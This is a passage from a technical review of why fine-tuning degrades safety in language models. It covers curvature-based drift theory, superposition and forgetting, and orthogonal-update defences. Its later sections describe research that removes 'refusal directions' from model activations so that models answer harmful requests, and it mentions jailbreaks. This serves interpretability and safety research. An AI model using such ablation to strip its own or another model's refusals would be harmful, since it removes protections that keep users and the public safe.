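3. Curvature turns the gradient toward them, so ‖F^½ P H g‖ ≥ γ for some positive γ. The matrix F^½ stretches each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue, so this length counts movement in sensitive directions more heavily.

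They treat training as a smooth path on which the weights always move against the current gradient. Time t is then roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, and early in training

θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −t g + ½t² H g

By the second condition, the first term contributes almost nothing inside the safety subspace. The other term contributes a weighted length of at least γt²/2. This bound is the quadratic drift theorem. Safety loss is half the square of this length, so it is at least γ²t⁴/8, and doubling the training time multiplies this lower bound by 16.

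Springer and colleagues propose that this fourth-power law explains sudden safety failures. It fits cases where a model stays safe for a while and then fails quickly, but it fits immediate failure less well because t⁴ is tiny when t is small. An update that overlaps with the safety subspace from the first step does damage in proportion to t², which is larger than t⁴ early in training.

### An example with two weights

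Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and starts at (0, 0). Its task loss is ½(x − 1)² + cxy + ½y², and its safety loss is ½λy², so safety depends only on y. The gradient of the task loss is (x − 1 + cy, cx + y), which at the start is (−1, 0) and has no y component.

With c = 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, the first step goes to (0.1, 0). The gradient there is (−0.9, 0.05), so the second step goes to (0.19, −0.005), and the model has begun to lose safety. This happens because of the term cxy. Once x has grown, making y negative can lower the task loss further. Early in training, y ≈ −ct²/2.

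If λ = 100, the leading term gives a safety loss of about 0.005 at t = 0.2 and 0.08 at t = 0.4, a 16-fold increase. Solving the equations exactly gives 0.0038 and 0.048, a ratio of about 12, so the fourth-power law is already becoming inaccurate.

The example also shows an error in the paper. The main text gives the growth of safety loss as λγ²t⁴, but γ already includes the square root of λ. Here γ = c√λ = 5, and γ²t⁴/8 gives the correct loss of 0.005 at t = 0.2. Multiplying by λ again would give 0.5. The proof in the appendix ends with γ²t⁴. Doubling λ in this example doubles the loss, but the main text's formula would quadruple it, so using that formula would distort estimates of how damage depends on sharpness.

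### Gaps in the proof

Springer and colleagues' proof doesn't establish their claim that damage is inevitable under their three conditions. It relies on a quadratic approximation of safety loss, whose error can be as large as order the cube of the distance moved. That distance grows in proportion to t, so the error could be of order t³. For small t, this is larger than the t⁴ term that the proof is meant to establish.

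The neglected terms can matter. If we keep the same task loss but change the safety loss to ½λ(y + 0.25x²)², F and γ are unchanged at the starting point, so all three conditions still hold. But the perfectly safe weights now lie on the curve y = −0.25x² instead of a straight line. Curvature in the task loss still bends the path of ordinary training, but that path happens to follow the safe curve closely, so the safety loss at t = 0.4 is about 0.0006 instead of 0.048.

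The theory also assumes that the starting model is optimal, meaning its replies already follow the ideal distribution on every relevant prompt. Any small change can then only make safety worse, and the loss has no term proportional to the change. Real models aren't optimal. The untouched Qwen model had an average harmfulness grade of 1.24, not 1, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a Qwen model that became safer after math training. When a model still has room to improve, safety has a nonzero gradient, so a small step can raise or lower it.

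An appendix replaces this assumption with a weaker one, that safety loss is at least the quadratic term minus a cubic error for every small change. But if safety had a nonzero gradient, a small step along it would improve safety and violate that inequality. So the weaker assumption still requires the gradient to be zero at the starting point. Jung and colleagues use the KL divergence from the starting model, which avoids this problem but counts any change as drift, including improvements.

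### What happens if every step is projected

The drift theorem applies to training without projection. Projecting each step replaces −g with −(I − P)g, which has no component in the safety subspace. If P stays fixed, the sum of any number of such steps also has no component there, however much the task loss curves. In the original example, y and the safety loss both stay at 0. The task loss falls from 0.5 to 0 with projection and to −0.17 without it, so projection gives up a quarter of the possible improvement.

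Curvature cannot bend the path back into a fixed sensitive subspace if every step is projected, so Springer and colleagues are wrong to write that projection gives only temporary protection in that case. Their argument does apply to a precaution taken only at the start. Jung and colleagues, for example, pick training examples once, using gradients at the starting weights, so that the combined update helps the target task as much as possible while ½δᵀFδ stays within a limit. They report less unwanted change in other behaviors, but ordinary training then follows, and the method does not correct the path if later gradients change direction. In the two-weight example, the limit would not alter the first step, because ½δᵀFδ is zero for that step.

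Projection can still fail if the sensitive directions turn. For the earlier curved safety loss, ½λ(y + 0.25x²)², the sensitive direction at the start is the y axis. If we project that direction out of every step, y stays at 0 while x grows, and the model leaves the safe curve. At t = 0.4, the safety loss is about 0.037, roughly 65 times the loss from ordinary training. This happens because the sensitive direction at (x, 0) is (0.5x, 1), which tilts further from the y axis as x increases. A method that recomputed the direction at each step could follow the curve, just as recomputing the gradient would help in the earlier θ₁θ₂ example. The update can also damage safety if it moves far enough along weakly sensitive directions that the projection ignored.

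Springer and colleagues cover rotation in an appendix, but for a different purpose. They assume that F changes smoothly and has a gap between its dth eigenvalue and the next. The Davis-Kahan theorem then limits how far the subspace can turn for a given movement of the weights. They subtract this possible rotation from the drift, which leaves a lower limit of about γt²/2 − ρt², where ρ measures the rotation.

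So the appendix addresses whether rotation could cancel the drift in unprojected training. It doesn't prove that rotation damages a projected model. The correction is also of the same order as the drift, although the main text describes it as changing only constants and smaller terms. The limit is positive only if γ is more than 2ρ, while the appendix requires only that γ exceed ρ. By the proof's estimate, ρ is 10 and γ is 5 in the curved example, so the example fails even the appendix's looser condition.

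### Whether the sensitive directions move in real models

Guo and colleagues measured how the safety curvature of Llama-3.1-8B changes during training. They computed F separately for each weight matrix, using 100 harmful prompts paired with refusals. Extra safety training reduced F's largest eigenvalue by a factor of about 100 in most layers. After training on 100 harmless Alpaca examples, this eigenvalue continued to fall in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in one matrix of the last layer. In a comparable test with science questions, the last-layer increase was only 1.2-fold.

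This supports the claim that safety curvature changes during fine-tuning, but the rise in curvature may be a result of lost refusals rather than their cause. Guo and colleagues used fixed refusals as the replies instead of sampling replies from the model. In the one-weight example, this version of F is (1 − p)², where p is the probability of refusing. When p falls from 99% to 90%, the measured sharpness rises 100-fold, from 0.0001 to 0.01, simply because the model has become less sure of refusing. The same effect in reverse could explain much of the flattening after safety training.

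Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, found that fine-tuning did little to change the shape of the loss surface for harmful content. They moved the weights of a Llama-3 8B model along two directions, measured the loss at each point of a 20-by-20 grid, and compared the curvature of the resulting surface before and after fine-tuning. The surfaces differed by 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for general instructions.

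The two results can both be true, because Bach and colleagues computed the difference as one minus a correlation, which ignores overall scale. An 11-fold rise across the whole surface would count as no change. Their surface also covers only two directions out of billions. Neither result gives the angle between the most sensitive directions before and after fine-tuning, which matters most for a method that projects off a fixed subspace.

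### The Fisher spectra and the Overlap Score

Springer and colleagues tested two parts of their theory on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. To test the first condition, they took gradients from 100 safe replies in BeaverTails, a dataset of safe and unsafe replies. They used a random projection to compress the gradient for each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers, then computed F from the compressed gradients. The eigenvalues of F dropped sharply after the first few for every type of matrix they examined.

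Part of that result follows from the sample size, because a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues. Jung and colleagues point out that such an estimate always misses directions when there are fewer samples than weights. The steep drop in size among those 100 eigenvalues is more informative, but it isn't unique to safety. Guo and colleagues found that the eigenvalues were concentrated for both safety and science questions, though more so for safety. The top eigenvalue made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 for safety and 27% for science questions.

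For the other test, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and calculated an Overlap Score for each result. They flattened the weight update for each matrix, compressed it to a vector v in the same way, and computed vᵀFv. This is the quadratic estimate of safety loss without the factor of ½. It depends on the size of the update as well as its direction, so doubling an update quadruples its score.

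The datasets included three ordinary ones, an openly harmful one, and three that Springer and colleagues call "seemingly benign": risky financial advice, bad medical advice, and 100 Alpaca examples that other researchers chose because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. The table shows the average harmfulness grade on AdvBench.

| Training data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA |
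|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random 100 | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| Math, random 100 | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, selected 100 | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

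Springer and colleagues say that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two Llama models fine-tuned with LoRA, one on dialogue summaries and one on math, had harmfulness scores of 1.10, slightly below the original model's 1.11. Neither result shows damage, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that damage is unavoidable.

With full fine-tuning, the financial and medical data had Overlap Scores similar to those of the openly harmful data, and the ordinary datasets had much lower ones. The score worked well here, although training a model to give dangerous advice is a fairly obvious threat to safety. The selected Alpaca examples were an exception, because they raised harmfulness to about 3.7 in both models but their Overlap Scores didn't clearly differ from those of ordinary data. Springer and colleagues suggest that the random compression added noise or that Alpaca is too varied. The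 math data seems to be another exception when used to train Qwen, since it is in the low-scoring group but produced a harmfulness grade of 3.42.

With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest two explanations but tested neither. LoRA may add strong new directions to the weight matrices, which would make the original F a poor guide, or curvature may matter more when updates have low rank. This matters in practice because many people fine-tune with LoRA.

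*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Batra, Karuturi and colleagues) reports a much closer fit for the same kind of estimate. Across 30 tasks on LLaMA-3-8B, ½δᵀFδ accounted for 99.1% of the variation in how much alignment degraded. This supports using the quadratic formula to predict damage from a known update, but it doesn't show how the update came to overlap with sensitive directions.

The Overlap Score has the same limitation. It uses the finished weight update, so a high score could come from a gradient that pointed into the safety subspace from the first step, without any bending. To observe the predicted drift, researchers would need to record the part of the update inside the subspace throughout training and check that it starts near zero and then grows like t². Springer and colleagues don't report this measurement. They also don't test the third condition, because they consider the Hessian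 impractical to compute. But testing it requires only the product Hg, which can be estimated from the difference between two gradients taken a small step apart. Finding γ for a given model and dataset should therefore be feasible, at least with the approximate F they already have.

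## What toy models of superposition show

A projection method prevents new training from using the directions it protects. If a layer gave every feature its own perpendicular direction, protecting the features behind refusal would take up one direction per feature and would not affect the others. Under superposition, feature directions overlap, so protecting one feature changes what training does to the rest. Nobody has a full list of a real language model's features, so researchers study this problem in toy models, which are small networks trained on artificial data with known features.

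### When overlap pays

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) introduced the standard toy model in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Its input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A layer with only m dimensions, fewer than n, compresses the input into h = Wx, and a readout then tries to recover it:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

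ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of learned constants. Column i of W, written wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. Training minimizes the squared error between x′ and x, with more weight on the more important features.

Before the model adds the constant and applies the ReLU, its readout of feature i is ‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ plus an interference term (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ for every other feature j. Without the ReLU, interference never helps, so the model stores the m most important features in perpendicular directions and drops the rest. With the ReLU, the model does the same when features are usually active, but it stores more than m features as they become active less often.

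*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, works through the case of two features stored in one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the layer stores h = x₁ − x₂. The readout takes ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second. It is correct unless both features are active, in which case they cancel and it misses both. The expected squared error is 2p², compared with p for storing one feature and always guessing 0 for the other. At p = 0.05, these errors are 0.005 and 0.05, and the ReLU readout explains about 95% of each feature's variance. The best linear readout explains 50%, however rare the features are.

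Overlap is therefore worthwhile when features are rarely active together and a nonlinearity can filter out the interference. In one of Elhage and colleagues' experiments, the model stored five features, each active 5% of the time, in two dimensions and arranged them as a regular pentagon. At that rate, about 20% of inputs have exactly one active feature and only 2% have more. When one feature is active, the ReLU removes negative interference, and a slightly negative b can remove small positive interference too.

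Elhage and colleagues measure how much of a dimension each feature has to itself. Shi and colleagues call this the feature's capacity:

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length one, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. Each feature in an opposite pair has 1/2, and each corner of the pentagon has 2/5. The capacities in a layer add up to at most m. Capacity describes only the geometry, so a feature with low capacity could still strongly affect the model's behavior.

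Whether a model's features can all be perpendicular depends on how many it represents, which may be fewer than the number in the data. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which revisits the toy model with equally important features, notes that up to m represented features can all be perpendicular in m dimensions, but beyond m some must overlap. For d directions of length one, Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of d(d − m)/m on the total overlap, measured as the sum of squared inner products over all ordered pairs of different features.

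### Three features in a plane

The smallest interesting case for fine-tuning has three features in two dimensions. Place three directions of length one at 120 degrees to one another:

a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose a toy model represents three features as unit vectors 120° apart in two dimensions. Every pair has an inner product of −0.5, and each feature has a capacity of 2/3. If only one feature is active, a ReLU readout recovers it perfectly. If all three are equally active, their vectors add up to (0, 0), and no readout can distinguish that input from one with no active features.

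Suppose refusal depends on feature a, and fine-tuning should make the next layer respond to feature b. The input-side condition requires ΔW a = 0, so every row of ΔW must be a multiple of (0, 1). The update's effect therefore depends only on the input's vertical coordinate, which is 0.87 for b and −0.87 for c. This means the update changes the layer's output for c by the same amount as for b, but in the opposite direction.

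The simplest unprotected update would read along b, responding to b with strength 1 and to a and c with strength −0.5 each. The protected update, scaled up so that it also responds to b with strength 1, responds to a with strength 0 and to c with strength −1, so protecting a doubles the side effect on c.

If refusal depends on c as well as a, no useful update remains. The three directions add up to zero, so b = −a − c, and any update that gives zero on a and c also gives zero on b. Since a and c span the whole plane, the only such update is ΔW = 0.

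### When protected features fill the layer

The same null space argument applies in a layer of any size. If the layer has m dimensions, protecting m linearly independent features rules out every update, just as storing enough activations does. A model with superposition has more than m features, but only the protected ones restrict updates. If refusal depended on 1,000 independent directions in a layer with 4,096 dimensions, 3,096 dimensions would still be free. Protecting general knowledge, languages and coding ability as well could use up the rest.

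Approximate methods such as Gradient Projection Memory avoid this limit by allowing some change. If the directions they protect contain 95% of the squared length of a feature's direction, the unprotected part still has 22% of its length, because √0.05 ≈ 0.22. A rare feature may get no protection at all. If it appears in one of every thousand stored activations, at about the same strength as the others, it contributes about 0.1% of their total squared size, so a 95% threshold could exclude its direction completely. An unusual kind of harmful request might depend on such a feature.

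In a large layer, though, each side effect can be small. Suppose 40,960 features share 4,096 dimensions as evenly as possible. For any reading direction of length one, the squared responses to all the features then add up to 40,960/4,096, or 10. If an update reads along its target feature, the target accounts for 1 of that total and the other 40,959 features share the remaining 9, so the typical response to each is about 1.5% of the response to the target. With 100 other features active at equal strength, the combined side effect would be about 15% of the intended effect if the responses had random signs, and 150% if the signs all agreed.

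The sum is always 10 for evenly spread features, so projection can't lower it. As in the plane, projection shifts the response from protected features to unprotected ones. This is worthwhile if the protected list contains every feature that refusal depends on.

Real features are probably not spread evenly. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which a model makes concepts overlap because they are related. If the features behind refusal form a tight cluster, protecting them may require only a few directions. But a harmless chemistry question could then lie in the same cluster as a request for a poison, and learning to answer one could change the response to the other. Overlap can also be useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds toy models in which features that tend to occur together are arranged so that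 they reinforce each other's readouts.

### What sparsity and nonlinearity change

The null space argument uses a linear condition that may be stricter than a sparse model requires. If ΔW gives zero on a and on c, it also gives zero on 5a − 3c and every other linear combination of them, including those that no prompt produces. Sparse features produce only a small fraction of the possible combinations, but a linear condition can't be restricted to that fraction.

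A nonlinear layer can respond to a new feature without disturbing old ones that are not orthogonal to it. In the plane example, fine-tuning could add a neuron that computes ReLU(b·h). The neuron outputs 1 for b. For a or c alone, the inner product is −0.5, so the ReLU outputs 0. The neuron therefore does not affect either old feature on those inputs, even though its weights are orthogonal to neither. Exact projection would have ruled out this neuron, so orthogonality is not necessary for independence in this case.

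This filtering works because the neuron was inactive before the update, but fine-tuning usually changes neurons that the model already uses. If a neuron had the value 1 on feature a and the same update subtracted 0.5, its output would fall to 0.5. The filtering also gets less reliable as more features become active at once, since small positive overlaps can together exceed the threshold.

Shi and colleagues compare how wide a layer must be for different methods to recover the features stored in it. Ignoring logarithmic factors, one fixed linear map that recovers every combination of up to k active features needs a width that grows roughly as k², while a method that searches for the few active features can work with a width that grows roughly as k, given suitable feature directions. Language model layers apply linear maps and simple nonlinear operations and don't run such a search, so it is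 unclear how much of this advantage they get.

### How new training moves old features

So far the old features have stayed in place while a later layer changed, but training also moves the features themselves. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) describes forgetting as changes in the direction and length of features. Either change can reduce a feature's capacity, by increasing its overlap with other features or by making it fade relative to them. Even a feature that keeps its capacity can become misaligned with the readout that used it, so that later layers receive the wrong signal. Retraining the readout can repair misalignment, but later layers can't recover capacity that an earlier layer has lost.

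They study this in a model that combines feature directions φᵢ with a readout vector w. If fᵢ is the strength of feature i in the input, the model's output is w·(f₁φ₁ + f₂φ₂ + …). When the model trains on a new task with targets y, the average change in feature i at each step is

Δφᵢ = −η (Σⱼ γⱼKᵢⱼ − βᵢ) w

Here η is the learning rate, γⱼ = w·φⱼ is how strongly the new readout picks up feature j, Kᵢⱼ is the average of fᵢfⱼ, and βᵢ is the average of y fᵢ. The bracket is the average product of the output error and fᵢ. So a feature moves only if it is active while the new task's output is wrong, and only along the new readout.

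Suppose an old feature points along (1, 0) and is always active with strength 1 in a new task, but is irrelevant to that task, so it should contribute zero to the output. The new readout, w = (0.6, 0.8), reads the feature at strength 0.6. If w stays fixed because other features depend on it, training removes the feature's component along w and leaves the feature at (0.64, −0.48). This shrinks it to 80% of its original length and turns it by 37 degrees, so an old readout along (1, 0) now reads 0.64 instead of 1. Adding a second new readout in a different direction would shrink the feature to zero, because only the zero vector is perpendicular to both readouts.

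More readouts therefore leave fewer dimensions in which an old feature can lie without disturbing the new task. There are m − 1 such dimensions with one readout and m − p with p independent readouts. When Masip and colleagues increased the number of readouts in their experiments, they found more overlap, fading and forgetting.

Their equation also gives a simple case in which output-side orthogonality works. If an old readout is perpendicular to every new one, movement along the new readouts doesn't change its output. But the main experiments used five tasks with five readouts each in a 20-dimensional layer, where 25 readouts cannot all be perpendicular to one another.

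#### The best and worst cases

The best case is two tasks that never activate the same features. The old task's features are then always zero while the model trains on the new task, so their directions don't move. Weight decay breaks this protection because it shrinks directions whether or not their features are active.

The worst cases involve shared features. A feature that counted toward a high output in the old task may count toward a low one in the new task, or it may be active but useless there. Masip and colleagues tested both cases with 80 features in 20 dimensions, training on 100,000 examples per task and averaging the results over five random seeds. Each feature was zero 90% of the time, so about eight were active at once when the tasks shared all of them. The forgetting score is the share of original performance lost on earlier tasks.

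With no shared features, forgetting was close to zero. With all features shared, it was 0.36 when the old features were roughly irrelevant to the new task, 0.33 when their roles were opposed, and 0.21 when their roles were the same. Forgetting occurred even in the last case because the new task reinforced the old features, making them about 44% longer, and the old readouts, set for shorter features, gave the wrong values. With freshly trained readouts, forgetting was almost zero.

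Opposed roles did more lasting damage. Forgetting was still 0.16 with fresh readouts, although the features had also grown about 44% longer and kept their capacity. Masip and colleagues suggest that training had rearranged the features so that interference that used to cancel no longer did. Capacity doesn't reflect this kind of damage because it is calculated from squared overlaps, which removes their signs.

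#### Depth and shared outputs

The best case depends heavily on having one layer. Each feature has its own entry in the toy model's input, so training on some features can't change the weights for others. Features that don't overlap in the data therefore meet the input-side condition automatically. A second layer would receive activations in which the features already overlap, so an update for a new feature could affect an old one. When Masip and colleagues added linear layers, forgetting became severe for shared features and appeared even for separate ones. The separate features lost little capacity, but their vectors grew longer, so the old readouts no longer decoded them correctly.

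Language models also use the same output layer for every task. Masip and colleagues show that shared outputs add a second force, which pushes active features away from the readouts of old answers. With the loss that language models use, this force is proportional to the probability the model gives the old answer. If a model gives "Sorry" almost no probability on a math problem, training on that problem would create almost no such pressure against refusing. The pressure should be much stronger when training on borderline requests that the model would otherwise decline. This may be one reason why harmless datasets differ so much in the damage they do.

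Masip and colleagues also followed features in a real but small network, a six-layer vision transformer with 128 dimensions. The network learned five tasks, each of which was to sort photographs into two classes, and had a separate output layer for each task. They identified features with a crosscoder, a tool for finding a common set of features in several versions of a network, and tracked the five most important features for each task.

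Accuracy on old tasks fell while the overlap between features stayed fairly stable and the old features mostly faded. To test whether accuracy fell because the features no longer aligned with the old output layers, Masip and colleagues rebuilt those layers from the features' new directions. This restored accuracy on the first task but barely helped on the others, which suggests that fading was the main cause. Overlap played a larger part when all the tasks shared one output layer. These results come from one small network and rely on estimated features, so they mainly show that forgetting need not come from growing overlap.

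### Overlap without forgetting

Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) tested the link between overlap and forgetting more directly in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*. They passed 50 known features through a fixed random network to produce signals of 2,000 numbers. A second fixed network assigned each example to one of 25 classes. The network under study had to compress the signals and predict the class. It had only nine dimensions for this in one setting and five in another.

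The network learned tasks one after another, each with different features. During later tasks, it also saw some old examples again (replay). At intervals, Wasilewski and colleagues activated one feature at a time and recorded the length R of its direction, which they call its strength. They also recorded its overlap S, the sum of the squared projections of all the other features onto that direction. They fitted an equation that uses R, S and the time since a feature first appeared to predict how fast it gains or loses strength.

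Sparser features overlapped more, as in the original toy model, but more overlap didn't always mean more forgetting. Weak features with high overlap lost the most strength. Strong features were retained well even when they overlapped heavily, and for some of them more overlap was associated with slightly better retention. Features were also more fragile soon after the network first learned them. Overlap dipped when a new task began, then recovered and kept growing.

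A feature's capacity, R²/(R² + S), helps explain this because it depends on both strength (R) and overlap (S). With an overlap of 1, a feature of strength 2 has a capacity of 0.8, while one of strength 0.5 has a capacity of 0.2. The features with little capacity are the vulnerable ones.

The study measured feature strength but did not link it to accuracy on old tasks, and the terms of the fitted equation varied between runs. Replay may also have kept strong features strong. Math data used to fine-tune a chat model usually contains no refusals, so refusal features may not get this support. Still, the result is evidence against using overlap alone to predict which behavior fine-tuning will damage.

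### Evidence from language models

The main obstacle outside toy models is that the features are unknown. Researchers estimate them with tools such as sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation as a combination of a few learned directions. Shi and colleagues report that these tools can split one feature into several, merge several into one, or produce different results at different sizes. They also found no trained network in which anyone had measured the number of features per dimension in a layer, using a stated list of features and standard of accuracy. So nobody knows whether the features behind refusal fill a layer of a real chat model, as the strict null space argument requires.

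In *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) offer a theory of how fine-tuning could damage general abilities through superposition. Pretraining data is so varied that any two features rarely occur together, which favors storing them in nearly perpendicular directions. A narrow fine-tuning dataset can make two features occur together almost every time. If the layer has too few dimensions, merging the two features into one direction halfway between them lowers the loss on that dataset and frees a dimension.

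After two perpendicular features merge, the model represents an input that contains only the first as half of each. For example, if every chemistry question in a dataset is harmless, training might merge "about chemistry" with "harmless", and the model would then represent a request for a nerve agent as partly harmless. Fine-tuning could make a model stop refusing harmful requests this way, but the theory compares finished arrangements of features, and a short fine-tuning run may stop long before it reaches one.

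Chen and colleagues also argue that orthogonal weight updates can interact through nonlinear operations. Suppose one update adds (1, 1) to the values of two neurons and another adds (1, −1). The additions are perpendicular, but both raise the first neuron by 1. If that neuron starts at −1.5 and a ReLU follows, either update alone leaves its output at 0, while both together raise it to 0.5. Whole-update and output-side orthogonality therefore don't rule out this kind of interaction. It doesn't occur when an update gives zero on the protected input, because the update then adds nothing to either neuron.

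Their remedy is a training loss that limits how far the model's preference for the correct next word shifts relative to each competing word. Across three model families and 14 tasks, it beat representative methods of six kinds, including orthogonal ones, on both the new task and general abilities. This supports the remedy, but a method that controls outputs directly could work well even if merged features don't cause the damage.

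The most direct evidence linking overlap to side effects of fine-tuning comes from Minegishi and colleagues (2026), whose work Shi and colleagues review. Models trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can start to give harmful answers on unrelated topics. Minegishi and colleagues argue that this happens because strengthening one feature also strengthens others whose directions overlap with it. In three sizes of Gemma 2, in Llama-3.1 8B and in gpt-oss 20B, they found that the features in data that causes this problem lie closer to harmful features than those in data that doesn't.

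They then tested the idea on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with a mixture of secure and insecure code. Removing the half of the examples closest to toxic features reduced the number of misaligned answers by about a third, from 87 to 57. Removing the same number at random had a smaller effect, and removing examples selected by a language model had about the same effect. The test used only eight questions. The result gives some support to the idea that overlap causes side effects, but the filter changed the training data, not the direction of the weight updates, so the experiment did not test whether orthogonal updates would prevent them.

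## Experiments on refusal directions inside language models

Refusal is a convenient feature to look for in a chat model because researchers can remove a candidate direction from the model's activations while it responds to harmful requests, then count how many it still refuses.

### One direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that one direction largely controls refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. To find this direction, they took the difference between each model's average activations on harmful instructions and on harmless ones. The activations came from the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer takes as input and adds its output to.

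Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests refused far fewer after this mean-difference direction was removed. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests too. For example, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

Removing the refusal direction barely affected most other abilities. In the largest model from each of five families, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and math changed by 1.5 points or less. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common false beliefs, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because its questions on stereotypes and conspiracy theories are close to topics that models refuse. The experiment didn't test whether fine-tuning a model to improve its math would leave refusal intact.

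Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof and leave open whether the direction represents refusal itself or something else, such as harm or danger. Zhao and colleagues (2025) later extracted separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, according to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages. A model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safety training) has stopped it from refusing.

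### Refusal cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions by optimization instead of averaging. They froze the model's weights and adjusted the entries of the direction by gradient descent. A direction scored well on their three-part loss if removing it reduced refusals of harmful requests, adding it caused refusals of harmless ones, and removing it left answers to harmless requests unchanged.

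In seven models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, the optimized directions controlled refusal about as well as the mean-difference ones and had fewer side effects. For example, removing the mean-difference direction from Gemma 2 9B lowered its TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the optimized direction lowered it to 56.7. Optimization can also impose conditions on a direction, such as being perpendicular to one already found.

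Wollschläger and colleagues used this to look for refusal cones. A cone here is the set of all directions you can make by adding non-negative multiples of a few perpendicular vectors. For example, the cone made from (1, 0) and (0, 1) is the quarter of the plane where neither coordinate is negative. Every direction in a refusal cone should control refusal.

The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. They then drew 256 random directions from each cone and measured the effect of removing each one. Removing the weakest directions had much less effect as the number of dimensions grew. Performance held up at more dimensions in larger Qwen models than in smaller ones, possibly because their activations are wider (5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one). In Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped clearly at five dimensions.

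The infinitely many refusal directions in a cone could all act on one mechanism. Suppose refusal depended only on the direction (0.71, 0.71). Removing either (1, 0) or (0, 1) from an activation along this direction would halve its component in that direction. Both vectors would therefore count as refusal directions, and they are perpendicular, even though the model has only one mechanism. With five perpendicular vectors at equal angles to the true direction, removing any one would reduce the component by only a fifth. A single mechanism could therefore produce a cone that gets weaker with each added dimension, so showing that there are several mechanisms requires a different test.

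### Perpendicular directions that affect each other

For that test, Wollschläger and colleagues took the mean-difference direction v and searched for a second refusal direction r with r·v = 0. Both have length one. Removing v from an activation x gives x − (v·x)v, and the component of the result along r is

r·(x − (v·x)v) = r·x − (v·x)(r·v) = r·x

The removal therefore does not change the strength of r at the layer where it takes place. If perpendicular directions were independent, the removal would not change r's strength in later layers either.

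To check this, Wollschläger and colleagues ran 128 harmful requests through the model with and without one of the directions removed. At every layer, they recorded the cosine similarity between the activation and each direction, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. Removing r weakened v in the later layers, and removing v likewise affected r. They saw the same kind of interaction in other models and on a larger set of requests.

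A small example shows how this can happen. Let an activation have three entries: its component along v, its component along r, and everything else. Suppose it is (1, 2, 10), and the next layer adds half of the second entry to the first:

- Without any removal, the activation becomes (2, 2, 10).
- With r removed first, it is (1, 0, 10). The next layer has nothing to copy, so the activation stays at (1, 0, 10).

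The component along v is 1 in both cases before the next layer, but afterward it is 2 in one case and 1 in the other. A linear operation is enough to cause this, because layers ordinarily read one direction and write to another. The effect would occur even if every feature had its own perpendicular direction, though superposition could add to it.

### Directions that pass a stricter test

Wollschläger and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one does not change the cosine similarity between the other and the activations at any layer in a chosen set. This criterion covers linear and nonlinear effects, including those that build up over several layers.

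Removing one of two perpendicular directions shortens the activation, so its cosine similarity with the other generally cannot stay exactly the same. In the example above, removing r raises the cosine similarity with v from 0.098 to 0.100, although the component along v is still 1. In practice, Wollschläger and colleagues looked for directions that kept such changes small by adding a penalty term to their loss. They applied the penalty to the first 90% of the layers, because applying it closer to the output constrained the model's answers too much.

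In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers found a refusal direction that barely affected the mean-difference direction and was barely affected by it. They then looked for more directions, requiring each to be independent of all the earlier ones, and found several whose removal reduced refusal more than removing a random direction did.

These directions were weaker, though. Removing the first one led to harmful answers roughly 36% of the time, compared with 53% to 80% for the mean-difference directions across the seven models. The effect declined further with each additional direction. The models may have only a few independent refusal mechanisms, or the search may get harder with each added condition.

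In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of the independent directions together reduced refusal further, and removing four of them had a larger effect than removing the mean-difference direction alone. Removing several mean-difference directions from different layers did not produce this gain. This is good evidence that parts of refusal are separable, and it counts against the view that everything in a language model is too entangled to be independent. But Wollschläger and colleagues could find these parts only by intervening on the model. The perpendicular pair in the earlier test would have seemed just as independent if judged only by the angle between them.

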